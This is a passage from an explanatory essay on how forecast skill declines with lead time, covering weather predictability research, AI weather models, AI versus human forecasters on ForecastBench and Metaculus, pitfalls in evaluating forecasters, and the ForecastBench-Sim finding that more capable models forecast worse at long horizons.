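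| 500 hPa height, south | 19 | 21.5 |
| Temperature, north | 23 | >28 |
| Temperature, south | 16.5 | 25 |
| Temperature, tropics | 22 | >28 |
| West–east wind, north | 17 | 23 |
| West–east wind, tropics | 21.5 | 26 |

Across all the variables and regions studied, each extra day of averaging lengthened the horizon by about half a day. Averaging over larger areas also helped, though usually less. Forecasts of an eight-day mean had significantly more skill than the separate forecasts within those eight days had on average, so the gain from averaging over time did not come only from including earlier, easier days.

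Averaging helps because it cancels fast, unpredictable changes and leaves slow ones. Suppose that, three weeks ahead, a predictable slow signal accounts for 10% of the variation in daily temperature, and the rest is random and independent from day to day. Even a perfect forecast of the slow signal would have a correlation of only 0.32 with the temperature on a given day. Averaging over seven days cuts the variance of the random part to a seventh, so the slow signal accounts for 44% of the variation and the correlation rises to 0.66. The gain is smaller in practice because the weather on one day is correlated with the weather on the next.

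Technical choices also changed the measured horizon. The correction for average error lengthened the horizon for eight-day mean temperature in the tropics from 6.5 days to more than 28, although the atmosphere and the model were the same. When Buizza and Leutbecher used only 28 start dates spread over the year instead of all 107, the horizon for 500 hPa height fell from 21 days to 18.5 in the north and from 19 to 16.5 in the south. A small advantage over climatology is harder to detect with fewer cases.

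A forecast can therefore have detectable skill for three weeks and still stop being useful for most purposes after ten days. Single forecasts that keep realistic storms and fronts lose skill sooner than ensembles, because they increasingly put those features in the wrong place. Decancq and colleagues tested six AI models on temperature over land 10 to 15 days ahead, during periods that included six recent extreme heat events. Only FuXi and ArchesWeather had a smaller typical error than climatology on average, by 8.0% and 5.3% respectively. Both achieved this with unusually smooth maps. At 15 days, FuXi's advantage was 3.0% and ArchesWeather had none.

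When Decancq and colleagues scored only the places and times of extreme heat, all the models beat climatology comfortably. This test favors the models, because choosing cases that turned out far from average guarantees that climatology will do badly and leaves out any false alarms on ordinary days.

### The slow signals behind forecasts for weeks 3 to 6

Beyond two weeks, most of the remaining skill comes from slowly changing parts of the climate system. Warm or cool areas of ocean can last for months and alter the odds of different kinds of weather above them. Soil moisture and the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, have similar effects. So does the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of tropical storms that moves eastward over several weeks. Buizza and Leutbecher report that in 2013 ECMWF could predict the oscillation about 27 days ahead, after gaining roughly a day of lead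 time each year since 2004.

These signals shift the odds without determining the weather on any particular day. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) scored ECMWF's forecasts of weekly averages on 102 start dates from December 2023 to November 2025. At each place they correlated the forecast departures from normal with the actual ones over time, then averaged over the map:

| | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
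|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature over land | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Sea-level pressure | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Rain and snow over land | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

A forecast with a correlation of 0.18 explains about 3% of the variation in weekly temperature. An energy company that buys fuel every week for years could profit from such a forecast, but it wouldn't help someone planning a single outdoor wedding.

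Dong and Mengaldo built their own AI model around the slow signals. Most AI weather models learn to reproduce the whole weather map, including details that nobody can predict a month ahead. Theirs learns to predict a compressed description of each coming week, so its training puts less emphasis on those details. Its correlation for temperature in week 6 was 0.23.

### Can a better start extend forecasts beyond 30 days?

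Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit by asking whether any starting state would have given a good forecast for longer. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Because it is a neural network, a computer can calculate how a small change to any number in its starting state would change its forecast error days later.

Researchers ran a two-day forecast starting from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather. They compared the forecast with what had happened, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this up to 100 times. Then they lengthened the forecast by three days and continued adjusting from the improved starting state. The adjustments ended up about as large as the usual uncertainty in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

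They did this for 732 start times, two a day throughout 2020, using the first 14 days of weather after each one. The average squared error at ten days fell by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. An 86% cut in squared error is a cut of about 63% in root-mean-square error. For 61 of the start times, they used more precise arithmetic and 32 days of weather instead of 14. The anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height then stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and was still significantly higher than in the ordinary forecasts at 33 days.

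No forecaster could have issued these forecasts, because finding their starting states required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present the forecasts as proof that such states exist and leave open whether anyone could identify one in time to use it.

Vonich and Hakim also define the limit differently from Lorenz, as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. Lorenz asked how long two almost identical starting states remain similar. A forecast from one starting state could follow the real weather for 30 days, while forecasts from others that no instrument could distinguish from it go wrong after 15. A forecaster has to choose a starting state before knowing what the weather will be. When Vonich and Hakim slightly changed GraphCast's starting state, the resulting errors soon began to double about once a day. At that rate, ten more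 days of skill would require an initial error about a thousand times smaller.

A second objection is that the adjustments may have corrected GraphCast's own mistakes instead of errors in the estimated starting weather. Small changes to a chaotic model's starting conditions have large effects later, so they can offset the model's flaws. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather. Its squared error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. An earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models, but the gains differed in this larger sample.

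Pangu-Weather could use only part of each adjusted set of starting conditions, so the test may understate how much of the improvement was real. Even so, the 21% improvement is better evidence about the atmosphere than the 86%, because it remained when a different model was used.

Vonich and Hakim answer some other doubts well. Most variables in the improved forecasts varied about as much as in the real atmosphere, so the forecasts were not simply smoother. Repeating the procedure on twelve cases with a different reconstruction of past weather gave similar improvements. They also argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have produced a forecast that followed the real atmosphere for a month. In their view, these errors may affect the large-scale flow only weakly.

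That argument is weaker if the adjustments can make up for the small-scale motions that GraphCast omits. Matching 128 later weather maps is a less demanding test than it sounds, because each starting state contains more than ten million adjustable numbers, and successive maps are so alike that they hold far less independent information than 128 unrelated maps would.

### AI weather models without the butterfly effect

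In physics-based models, the smallest errors grow fastest, which predictability researchers now call the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models lack this effect. When they made tiny changes to the starting state of a physics-based model, the differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the standard AI models, the differences grew at the same moderate rate however small they were at the start.

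They traced this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. To test this, they used a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. In a model trained on all the variables at every time step, errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the true equations. Its forecast errors were about seven times larger.

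The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. As the step shrank from 24 hours to one, the growth of small errors became more like that in a physical model, but the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This result is harder to interpret than that of the simplified experiment because the one-hour version needs 24 times as many steps to forecast the same day, which gives it more chances to add its own errors. It also produced small-scale variation that barely exists in its training data.

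Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained an AI model to predict weather backwards in time. Its predictions remained useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the equivalent forward model. Friction and mixing erase information in the real atmosphere, so the physical equations break down almost immediately when run backwards. The AI model had evidently learned a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere.

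If an AI model stands in for the real atmosphere in a perfect-model experiment, the estimated limit is therefore likely to be too long. This does not make its forecasts worse, because the model can learn the average effect of small storms on the large-scale flow without simulating each storm and the errors that come with it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also caution that physics-based models have their own faults, so disagreement with them does not prove an AI model wrong.

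The evidence that practical forecasts can have skill beyond two weeks currently comes from ensembles, averages and slowly changing signals. Vonich and Hakim's result is a reason to look for better estimates of the large-scale starting state, but it has not extended the range of any real forecast.

### Realistic weather two years ahead

An AI model can keep simulating weather long after its forecasts have lost all skill. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started nine AI models on 1 January 2021 and ran each for about two simulated years, feeding its output back as input. They checked whether the simulated weather stayed physically plausible, not whether it matched the actual weather on particular dates.

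In four models (Aurora, SFNO, Pangu-Weather and DLESyM), no variable grew without bound. Unbounded growth began after 8 or 9 days in FourCastNet, while GraphCast ran for at least 274 days without it. In AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, 500 hPa height began to grow without bound after 16 days, although AIFS is among the best models at ordinary lead times. Pangu-Weather, which receives no information about the date, stayed stable but lost the normal seasonal pattern of temperature after 181 days and settled into an unchanging state.

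The date affected the forecasts of two AI weather models, Aurora and AIFS, more than the starting weather did. When Lehmann and colleagues gave the models the weather of 1 January but labelled it 1 June, both moved to temperatures typical of June within days. Aurora also produced realistic weather when it started from random noise or a picture of a cat.

A model that does this has learned what weather looks like at each time of year, which is useful for studying the climate. But its map for a day next December gives no more information about that day than climatology does, and someone who judged the map by how realistic it looked could not tell.

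### What carries over to other kinds of forecasting

Forecasters in other fields can copy the basic method, which is to score the same target at every lead time, compare the scores with climatology and keep an unchanged system as a reference. But they will rarely have as many cases as weather forecasters do. Even weather forecasts are not fully independent, and Vonich and Hakim treated their 61 as only about 52 independent ones when they tested for significance. A thousand questions about one war or one election are far less independent. Having few independent cases will make the forecast-skill horizon look shorter than it is, as it did when Buizza and Leutbecher cut their start dates from 107 to 28.

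The predictability limit is harder to apply to AI advice, because estimating it takes a trustworthy model of the system. Meteorologists have equations for the motion of air, but nobody has them for a supplier's pricing decisions. Asking an AI adviser the same question twice, with slightly different wording, would measure the adviser's consistency, not the supplier's predictability. If the adviser stops beating the base rate after three months, a better adviser might still predict further ahead. In the tropics, a simple correction for average error extended the range of skillful weather forecasts by three weeks.

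Climatology also works best as a baseline when the climate is stable. Dong and Mengaldo removed the warming trend before scoring their temperature probabilities, so that a model would get no credit for knowing that the world is warming. Larger changes are harder to correct for. In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out that climate prediction differs from weather forecasting in more than lead time, because it concerns conditions that have not yet been observed. Prices and politics can change that much within a year. If new tariffs make every supplier raise its prices, a base rate from ten stable years becomes a very weak baseline, and an adviser that has only read about the tariffs will appear to have great foresight at every lead time.

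## AI forecasts of world events

ForecastBench applies part of the weather forecasters' method to world events. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute releases 500 questions, half of them built from public data with fixed templates. One of these "dataset questions" was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given 30-day period than its 30-day average over the previous year. Dataset questions have lead times of 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years.

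The other half are market questions from four prediction platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Each question gets a single forecast, and the lead time is however long the platform takes to settle it. The two halves count equally in a forecaster's overall score.

The difficulty adjustment differs between market and dataset questions. On a market question, the institute subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market gives an event 70%, a forecaster gives it 80% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, where lower is better. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates each question's difficulty from all forecasters' scores on it, allowing for how well each forecaster did on other questions. This works only if enough forecasters answer the same questions. GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters,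 as Bastani and colleagues point out, so comparing the two relied entirely on other models' scores.

### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

In the first round with human forecasters, in July 2024, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters clearly outperformed the best AI model, with an average Brier score of 0.096 against 0.122. The general public scored 0.121. By October 2025 the best model had passed the public but still trailed the superforecasters, with an adjusted score of 0.101 against their 0.081. In early 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* extrapolated the trend and projected parity with superforecasters in March or May 2027, depending on the scale used. The institute announced that AI had likely reached parity in July 2026, eight to ten months before those central estimates but within their wide intervals.

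"Likely parity" means that a statistical test found no significant difference in accuracy between an AI system and the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that two forecasters are equal, especially with little data. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' score on market questions was based on only 57 resolved questions in August 2026.

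The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, because its professionals and AI "bots" answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest round, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability). If the professionals gave 70% to something that happened, the bots would score −0.26 by giving it 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, which is equivalent to giving it 57%. The improvement since then is large, and the remaining gap is too small to matter for most decisions.

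The exact size of the gap between the bots and the professionals is uncertain. In the Spring 2026 round, Metaculus measured a score of −1.25 on 99 shared questions, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Where the professionals forecast 70%, this interval is compatible with bot forecasts from about 67% to 72%. The result applies only to a team of the best bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot.

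All these results rest on short lead times. The Cassi entry that Dominus analysed is dated to the 10 May 2026 round, and the institute announced parity on 16 July. By then, the entry's resolved dataset forecasts extended at most 30 days ahead, and its market questions had had at most 67 days to resolve. The superforecasters' dataset score covered lead times of up to a year.

Metaculus's Spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026, so no forecast was made more than about five months ahead. The Summer round is part of the same seasonal tournament series, so its lead times are probably similar.

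### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. In April 2026, it objected that most of the ForecastBench questions resolved by then were short-term and came from datasets, where AI systems benefit from plentiful data and clear base rates. *Not So Fast*, its response to the July announcement, added that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. It also said that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although research shows that they do better in teams.

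The complaint about teams is only partly right. Karger and colleagues report that about halfway through the nine-day exercise, the superforecasters entered a group stage where they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. But each question drew only about eight forecasts on average, and Good Judgment says that even its most basic jobs use at least 16 people. The exercise may well have understated what a good team can do.

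The institute had itself listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. For now, Metaculus's results are a better answer because its professionals made fresh forecasts, had three days for each question and could talk to one another. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus as reporting that the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin", but the Spring and Summer results, published in September and December, no longer support that claim.

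Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. A forecast of 92% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, so a perfect forecast scores only 0.0064 better. It would take many decisions to show that the superforecasters' advantage was real.

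The objection about short questions is the strongest of the three. The best current AI systems have not existed long enough to have a record of long-range forecasts, so neither a new round of human forecasts nor Metaculus's seasonal tournaments can resolve the objection.

### Why short questions dominate

Suppose an AI model enters all 13 ForecastBench rounds held over six months. By then, the 7-day answers are known for all 13 rounds, the 30-day answers for 11, the 90-day answers for seven and the 180-day answers for one. Three-quarters of the resolved results are therefore for forecasts made 30 days or less ahead, and none are for forecasts made a year or more ahead. Developers often replace a model before the answers to its one-year forecasts are known.

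A second problem affects questions about whether something will happen before a deadline. These questions can be settled early only if the event happens. Suppose the shop owner's adviser and a rival both forecast whether each of 1,000 suppliers will go out of business within ten years. Each supplier has a 5% chance of failing each year, so about 40% will fail within the decade. The adviser says 40% for each supplier, and the rival says 90%.

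| Scored after | Questions resolved | Suppliers that failed | Adviser's Brier score | Rival's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 50 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 3 years | 143 | 143 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 401 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

Until the deadline, the rival forecaster looks almost perfect because every question resolved by then is a failure. Adjusting for difficulty would not help, because the adjustment subtracts the same amount from both forecasters' scores on each question.

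The owner can still detect the rival's error after a year by counting the surviving suppliers. If the risk is the same every year, the rival's forecast of a 90% chance of failure over ten years implies about a 21% chance each year, or 206 failures among 1,000 suppliers in the first year. Only 50 failed, which matches the adviser's forecast of 40% over ten years, or about 5% a year.

The bias can also run the other way. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so before then the only answer that could be confirmed was "no". They found that questions whose early resolution gave away the answer made up at least 3.8% of one published test set and at least 10% of another. They recommend using only questions for which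 every possible answer could already have been confirmed.

ForecastBench's dataset questions avoid this bias because they ask about a fixed date, but its market questions are still exposed to it. In the benchmark's original design, Karger and colleagues scored unresolved market questions by comparing each forecast with the crowd's latest one. That reduces the bias, but it rewards forecasters for agreeing with the crowd even when the crowd is wrong.

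Waiting for long-term questions to resolve will not fully solve the problem either, because many of them may depend on the same event. Suppose 100 questions about policy all depend on who wins an election with even odds. A forecaster who answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty scores 0 or 1, so the expected score is 0.5. This gamble is much worse on average but has an even chance of topping the leaderboard. Paleka and colleagues warn that forecasting benchmarks can reward it.

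### Why tests on past questions flatter AI forecasters

Researchers could avoid the wait by testing a model on past events. They would choose a past date, ask about events after it, and tell the model to use only information available at the time. However, the model's training data may already include the outcomes.

Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which this can occur. A model's training data may run past its stated cutoff. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowing about later events. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. (They concede that it could have guessed, because people had been discussing a possible meeting in October.)

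Search engines also leak information about later events, because they use current ranking systems even when the pages are old. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became famous only with the Covid pandemic.

Even the choice of question can reveal the answer. Some researchers generate questions about past events from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask this before a body was found there. Paleka and colleagues found that, by exploiting such shortcuts, even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy on one set of questions made this way.

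*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, shows how much testing a model on past events can mislead. Every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to forecast US inflation for the current month and each of the next 12, before the actual figures were known. They also simulated forecasts for January 2019 to April 2024 by telling the model to assume an earlier date and ignore anything later.

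In the simulated test, the model's forecasts of current-month inflation were close to the actual figures up to April 2023, even though inflation swung widely. After that they became much less accurate, although inflation was steadier and should have been easier to predict. The decline began at the training-data cutoff that OpenAI gave when it announced the model, a year before the real-time forecasts started. This suggests that the model had been reproducing inflation figures from its training data instead of forecasting them.

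The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's published estimates of current inflation were more accurate than the model's in both tests, but the gap was much smaller in the simulated test. The model's real-time forecasts for later months were also stale, changing little as inflation moved.

The study is good evidence against tests on past data, but weaker evidence about how well AI can forecast inflation. The prompt contained no recent inflation figures, so by June 2025 the model was in effect forecasting the current month from information about two years old. The model was also old by the time the study appeared. A current system with access to the latest data might do much better, but only a real-time test could show whether it does.

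The safest rule is to test a model only on events after its release. But a model released six months ago can then be tested only on forecasts up to six months ahead. Older models can be tested on longer forecasts, but people making decisions now want to know about the newest ones.

### Human forecasts made decades ahead

The longest records of forecasts come from people. In his early study of expert judgment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events, most of them one to five years ahead. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject two claims often made in popular accounts of that work, that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts and that forecasting beyond a few years is futile.

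The early study found that experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields. They also had trouble beating base rates when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as lead time grew, at a rate that varied by region, period and subject. The study's data could not show whether forecasting beyond five years is possible.

The later paper does have such data. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of the 25-year answers became known in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, with 5% to 25% of cases changing over 25 years, to give forecasters a fair chance.

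At shorter range, specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as lead time increased. This suggests that knowledge that helps over five years can slow the decline in accuracy over 25.

The evidence is thin. Tetlock and colleagues say that the samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had little time to think. The results also depended heavily on a few events. When they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the specialists' advantage grew. When they assumed a nuclear war instead, it disappeared. Some of the skill may also have come from easy forecasts, such as that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a bomb.

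Few other records are comparable to this one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed past long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to score. Others were precise but hard to check, for example because nobody still collected the data needed.

Evaluators can check one part of a long-range forecast immediately. If the chance of an event in one period is f, and the risk stays the same, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is:

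P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years becomes 41% over 25 years. People often raise their estimates too little as the period gets longer. Someone who says 50% for five years and 60% for 25 is assuming that the risk drops from 50% in the first five years to about 5% in each later five-year period. There may be a reason for that drop, but the forecaster should be able to give it. The same check works on an AI model's forecasts, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

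### Is the limit in the forecaster or the world?

When accuracy falls with lead time, either the forecaster is missing something or the world has become harder to predict. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster gives it a chance f, the expected Brier score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

A forecast's expected Brier score is the sum of the event's own uncertainty, which no forecaster can remove, and the forecaster's error. If an event has a 70% chance and the forecaster gives it 90%, the expected score is 0.25, of which 0.21 comes from the event's uncertainty and 0.04 from the forecaster's error.

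Nobody can observe the true probability p of a real event, because history happens only once. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can return to a saved game and play it forward many times. If a city falls in 70 of 100 replays, its chance of falling was about 70%, and researchers can compare an AI model's forecast with that figure instead of with a single outcome. Simulated benchmarks such as ForecastBench-Sim share this advantage.

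Repeating this at several lead times would show how much of the decline comes from each part. But as with perfect-model experiments in weather forecasting, the result would apply to the simulation, and real politics may be more or less predictable. If the forecaster can see only part of the game, some of its error will also come from having less information than the saved file contains.

The most useful test of whether poor forecasts are due to the forecaster or to the events' unpredictability is whether a better forecaster can do better on the same kind of question at the same lead time. Metaculus's bots trailed the professionals by 20 points in mid-2025 and by almost nothing a year later. The professionals had already shown that those events were more predictable than the bots' earlier results suggested, so most of the earlier shortfall was due to the bots. Specialists did better than generalists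 on nuclear weapons, which supports a similar conclusion about the generalists. When everyone does equally badly, as specialists and generalists might on borders, the subject may be unpredictable, or nobody may yet have found the right information.

Researchers can also give a forecaster some of the missing information, as Scariolo did by giving the soil-moisture model data on the rain that later fell. Once next year's election is over, an evaluator could tell an AI model who won and measure how much its forecasts of later policy improve. If they improve a lot, most of the difficulty was in predicting the election. If they hardly improve, either the model used the information badly or the policy depended on something else.

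Repeated errors in the same direction also suggest that a forecaster is biased. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem in mathematics that year, and it did. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance do happen, but if all the misses came from chance, some should have been overestimates. However, some experts told Alexander that they saw no special problem with forecasts of AI, and a few years of surprises about one technology are far from independent.

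## When the better model at short lead times is worse at long ones

Most scored AI forecasts of world events are for no more than a few months ahead. This matters when choosing a model, because the best one at a week may not be the best at a year. In May 2026, Merrill and colleagues reported a setting in which the models that forecast best at short lead times tend to forecast worst at long ones.

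### A test with seven lead times

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark built on the strategy game Freeciv. Computer players run a game to turn 60, and the researchers turn its history into a report of about 300 lines on each civilisation's cities, technologies and money. A model reads the report and forecasts the state of the game at 30-turn intervals, up to 210 turns later. The simulation then continues, so the answers are available immediately. No model can have seen them in training, and the same kinds of question appear at every lead time.

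For numerical questions, such as how much gold a civilisation will hold, the model gives five estimates. For example, it predicts a 90% chance that the outcome will fall below its "90% estimate". The researchers score these estimates with CRPS and the yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score.

Merrill and colleagues then compared how well each model forecast with its general capability, measured by an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The table shows the rank correlation between the two, which would be +1 if the more capable model always forecast better and −1 if it always forecast worse. The table's yes-or-no results come from Lee and colleagues.

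| Turns ahead | Numerical questions, CRPS (28 models) | Yes-or-no questions, Brier score (31 models) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +0.67 | +0.63 |
| 150 | −0.36 | +0.29 |
| 180 | −0.32 | +0.46 |
| 210 | −0.42 | +0.56 |

If a buyer compared two randomly chosen models and picked the more capable one, a rough estimate is that it would be the better numerical forecaster about 74% of the time at 30 turns, but only about 36% of the time at 210 turns.

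The reversal does not depend on any one company's models. Leaving out each company in turn gave correlations between −0.35 and −0.53 at the longest lead time. Many of the 28 models are closely related, so the researchers also repeated the analysis with only the most capable model from each of 16 release families. The correlation strengthened to −0.68.

A bigger weakness is that all 2,310 numerical questions come from only 11 games. The published intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of models, but not from the choice of games.

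### Why higher estimates cost the stronger models

One civilisation in the benchmark's sample report had 220 gold at turn 55 and 261 at turn 60. By turn 270, it would have about 340,000 if its gold kept growing by the same percentage every five turns, but only about 2,000 if it kept growing by the same amount. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models were better at detecting accelerating growth and raised their upper estimates to allow for it. This helps over 30 turns, when growth has had little time to stop, but over 210 turns growth usually does stop because of wars, unrest or spending. In 91% of worlds, a treasury fell more than 40% below its peak.

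The results for individual quantities loosely fit this explanation. At 210 turns, the correlation was negative for all four quantities that often shrink: treasury (−0.46), territory (−0.36), population (−0.12) and number of cities (−0.10). It was positive for the number of technologies (+0.22), which can't fall, and for the overall score (+0.12). Only the treasury result was statistically significant by itself. Without the treasury questions, the overall correlation at 210 turns weakened from −0.42 to −0.26 and was no longer significant.

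The stronger models gave wider ranges than the weaker ones, so they were not overconfident in the usual sense. Their upper estimates were higher, while their lowest estimates were about the same. At 210 turns, outcomes for the four shrinking quantities exceeded the average model's 90th-percentile estimate 39% of the time, rather than the expected 10%. The stronger models came closer to 10%, but their upper estimates could be enormously too high.

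### How the Brier score can improve while CRPS gets worse

Suppose the shop owner has a new product that sells 100 units a week, and sales have been doubling every month. She asks two advisers what weekly sales will be in six months. If the doubling continues, the answer is 6,400.

- **The cautious adviser** gives a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of 200.
- **The bold adviser** gives a 20% chance of 100, a 50% chance of 200 and a 30% chance of 6,400.

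Growth stops, and sales turn out to be 200. The cautious adviser gave a 50% chance that sales would exceed 150 and gets a Brier score of 0.25. The bold adviser gave an 80% chance and gets 0.04, which is much better.

CRPS adds up the scores at every threshold, not just 150. The cautious adviser scores 0.25 at each threshold between 100 and 200 and is exactly right at every higher one, so its total is 25. The bold adviser scores only 0.04 at each threshold between 100 and 200, for a total of 4. But at every threshold from 200 to 6,400, it gave a 30% chance to something that did not happen. This adds 0.09 at each of 6,200 thresholds, or 558 in all. The bold adviser's CRPS is therefore 562, more than twenty times the cautious adviser's.

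The same thing happened with the models' own forecasts. Merrill and colleagues used the five estimates for the quantities that often shrink to calculate the probability that each outcome would exceed the typical value. Across all lead times, the correlation with capability was +0.50 when they scored the forecasts by the Brier score and −0.51 when they scored the same forecasts by CRPS.

Both scores are correct. The bold adviser serves the owner better if she only has to decide whether to hire a second assistant once sales pass 150, but its forecast of 6,400 could bankrupt her if she orders stock in proportion to it.

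The bold forecast can also be better by CRPS. If sales reach 6,400, the cautious adviser's CRPS is 6,225 and the bold adviser's is 3,042. The bold adviser has the better average CRPS if growth like this continues in more than about 14% of cases and sales stop at 200 in the rest. The result of a test comparing the two therefore depends heavily on how often growth continues in the cases the tester chose.

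A model can rank well by Brier score without having skill. For nine models that Lee and colleagues studied closely, the average Brier score was 0.205 at 30 turns, 0.287 at 150 and 0.264 at 210. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. At 210 turns, the more capable models scored better than the others, but the average model did worse than if it had always answered 50%.

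### Synthetic epidemics and the two sizes of Llama

To test the explanation, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics. In their model, new infections each day equal β × S × I ÷ N, where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I is the number infected, N is the population and β is the transmission rate. A fixed share of the infected, γ, recovers each day. Early on, almost everyone can catch the disease, so infections grow by a steady percentage. They start to fall when S ÷ N drops below γ ÷ β. If each case initially leads to 2.5 others, that happens once 60% of people have caught the disease. The researchers also cut transmission by 30% to 70% on a random day between day 70 and day 149.

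The researchers gave AI models 60 days of rising numbers, without saying what the numbers measured, and had them forecast up to 210 days further. The correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.57. In control series that rose in a straight line before suddenly dropping, it was +0.59, or +0.70 when the drop was permanent. A break in the trend is therefore not enough to cause the reversal. The researchers did not test accelerating growth that never breaks, where higher estimates would presumably have been more accurate.

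Comparing models from different companies can't show which part of "capability" is responsible, so Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each version continued 100 epidemic series and 100 straight-line series. The table gives the CRPS at 210 days. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series at both ends.

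| Version of Llama 3.1 | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, before post-training | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| Smaller, after | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
| Larger, before | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
| Larger, after | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

Larger model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. At 16 days, combining them had no significant extra effect. Neither made much difference to forecasts of the straight lines.

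No simulated population had more than a million people, so an error of 10¹⁶ means that the model forecast far more infections than there were people to infect. Anyone who knew the population could have capped the forecasts and removed nearly all of that error. The test was also unnatural for an assistant, because each model continued a list of numbers with no instructions. And post-training includes several kinds of training, so the result doesn't show which of them made the forecasts worse.

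### Measles, and how far the result extends

The best real-world evidence comes from measles in the United States before the vaccine. Merrill and colleagues avoided cherry-picking by using every combination of state and season from 1928 to 1962 with enough data, 1,339 in total. The models forecast from 12 weeks of case counts. More capable models tended to forecast better at two weeks, where the correlation between capability and forecast quality was +0.64, but worse at 20 weeks, where it was −0.41. The correlation crossed zero by about eight weeks.

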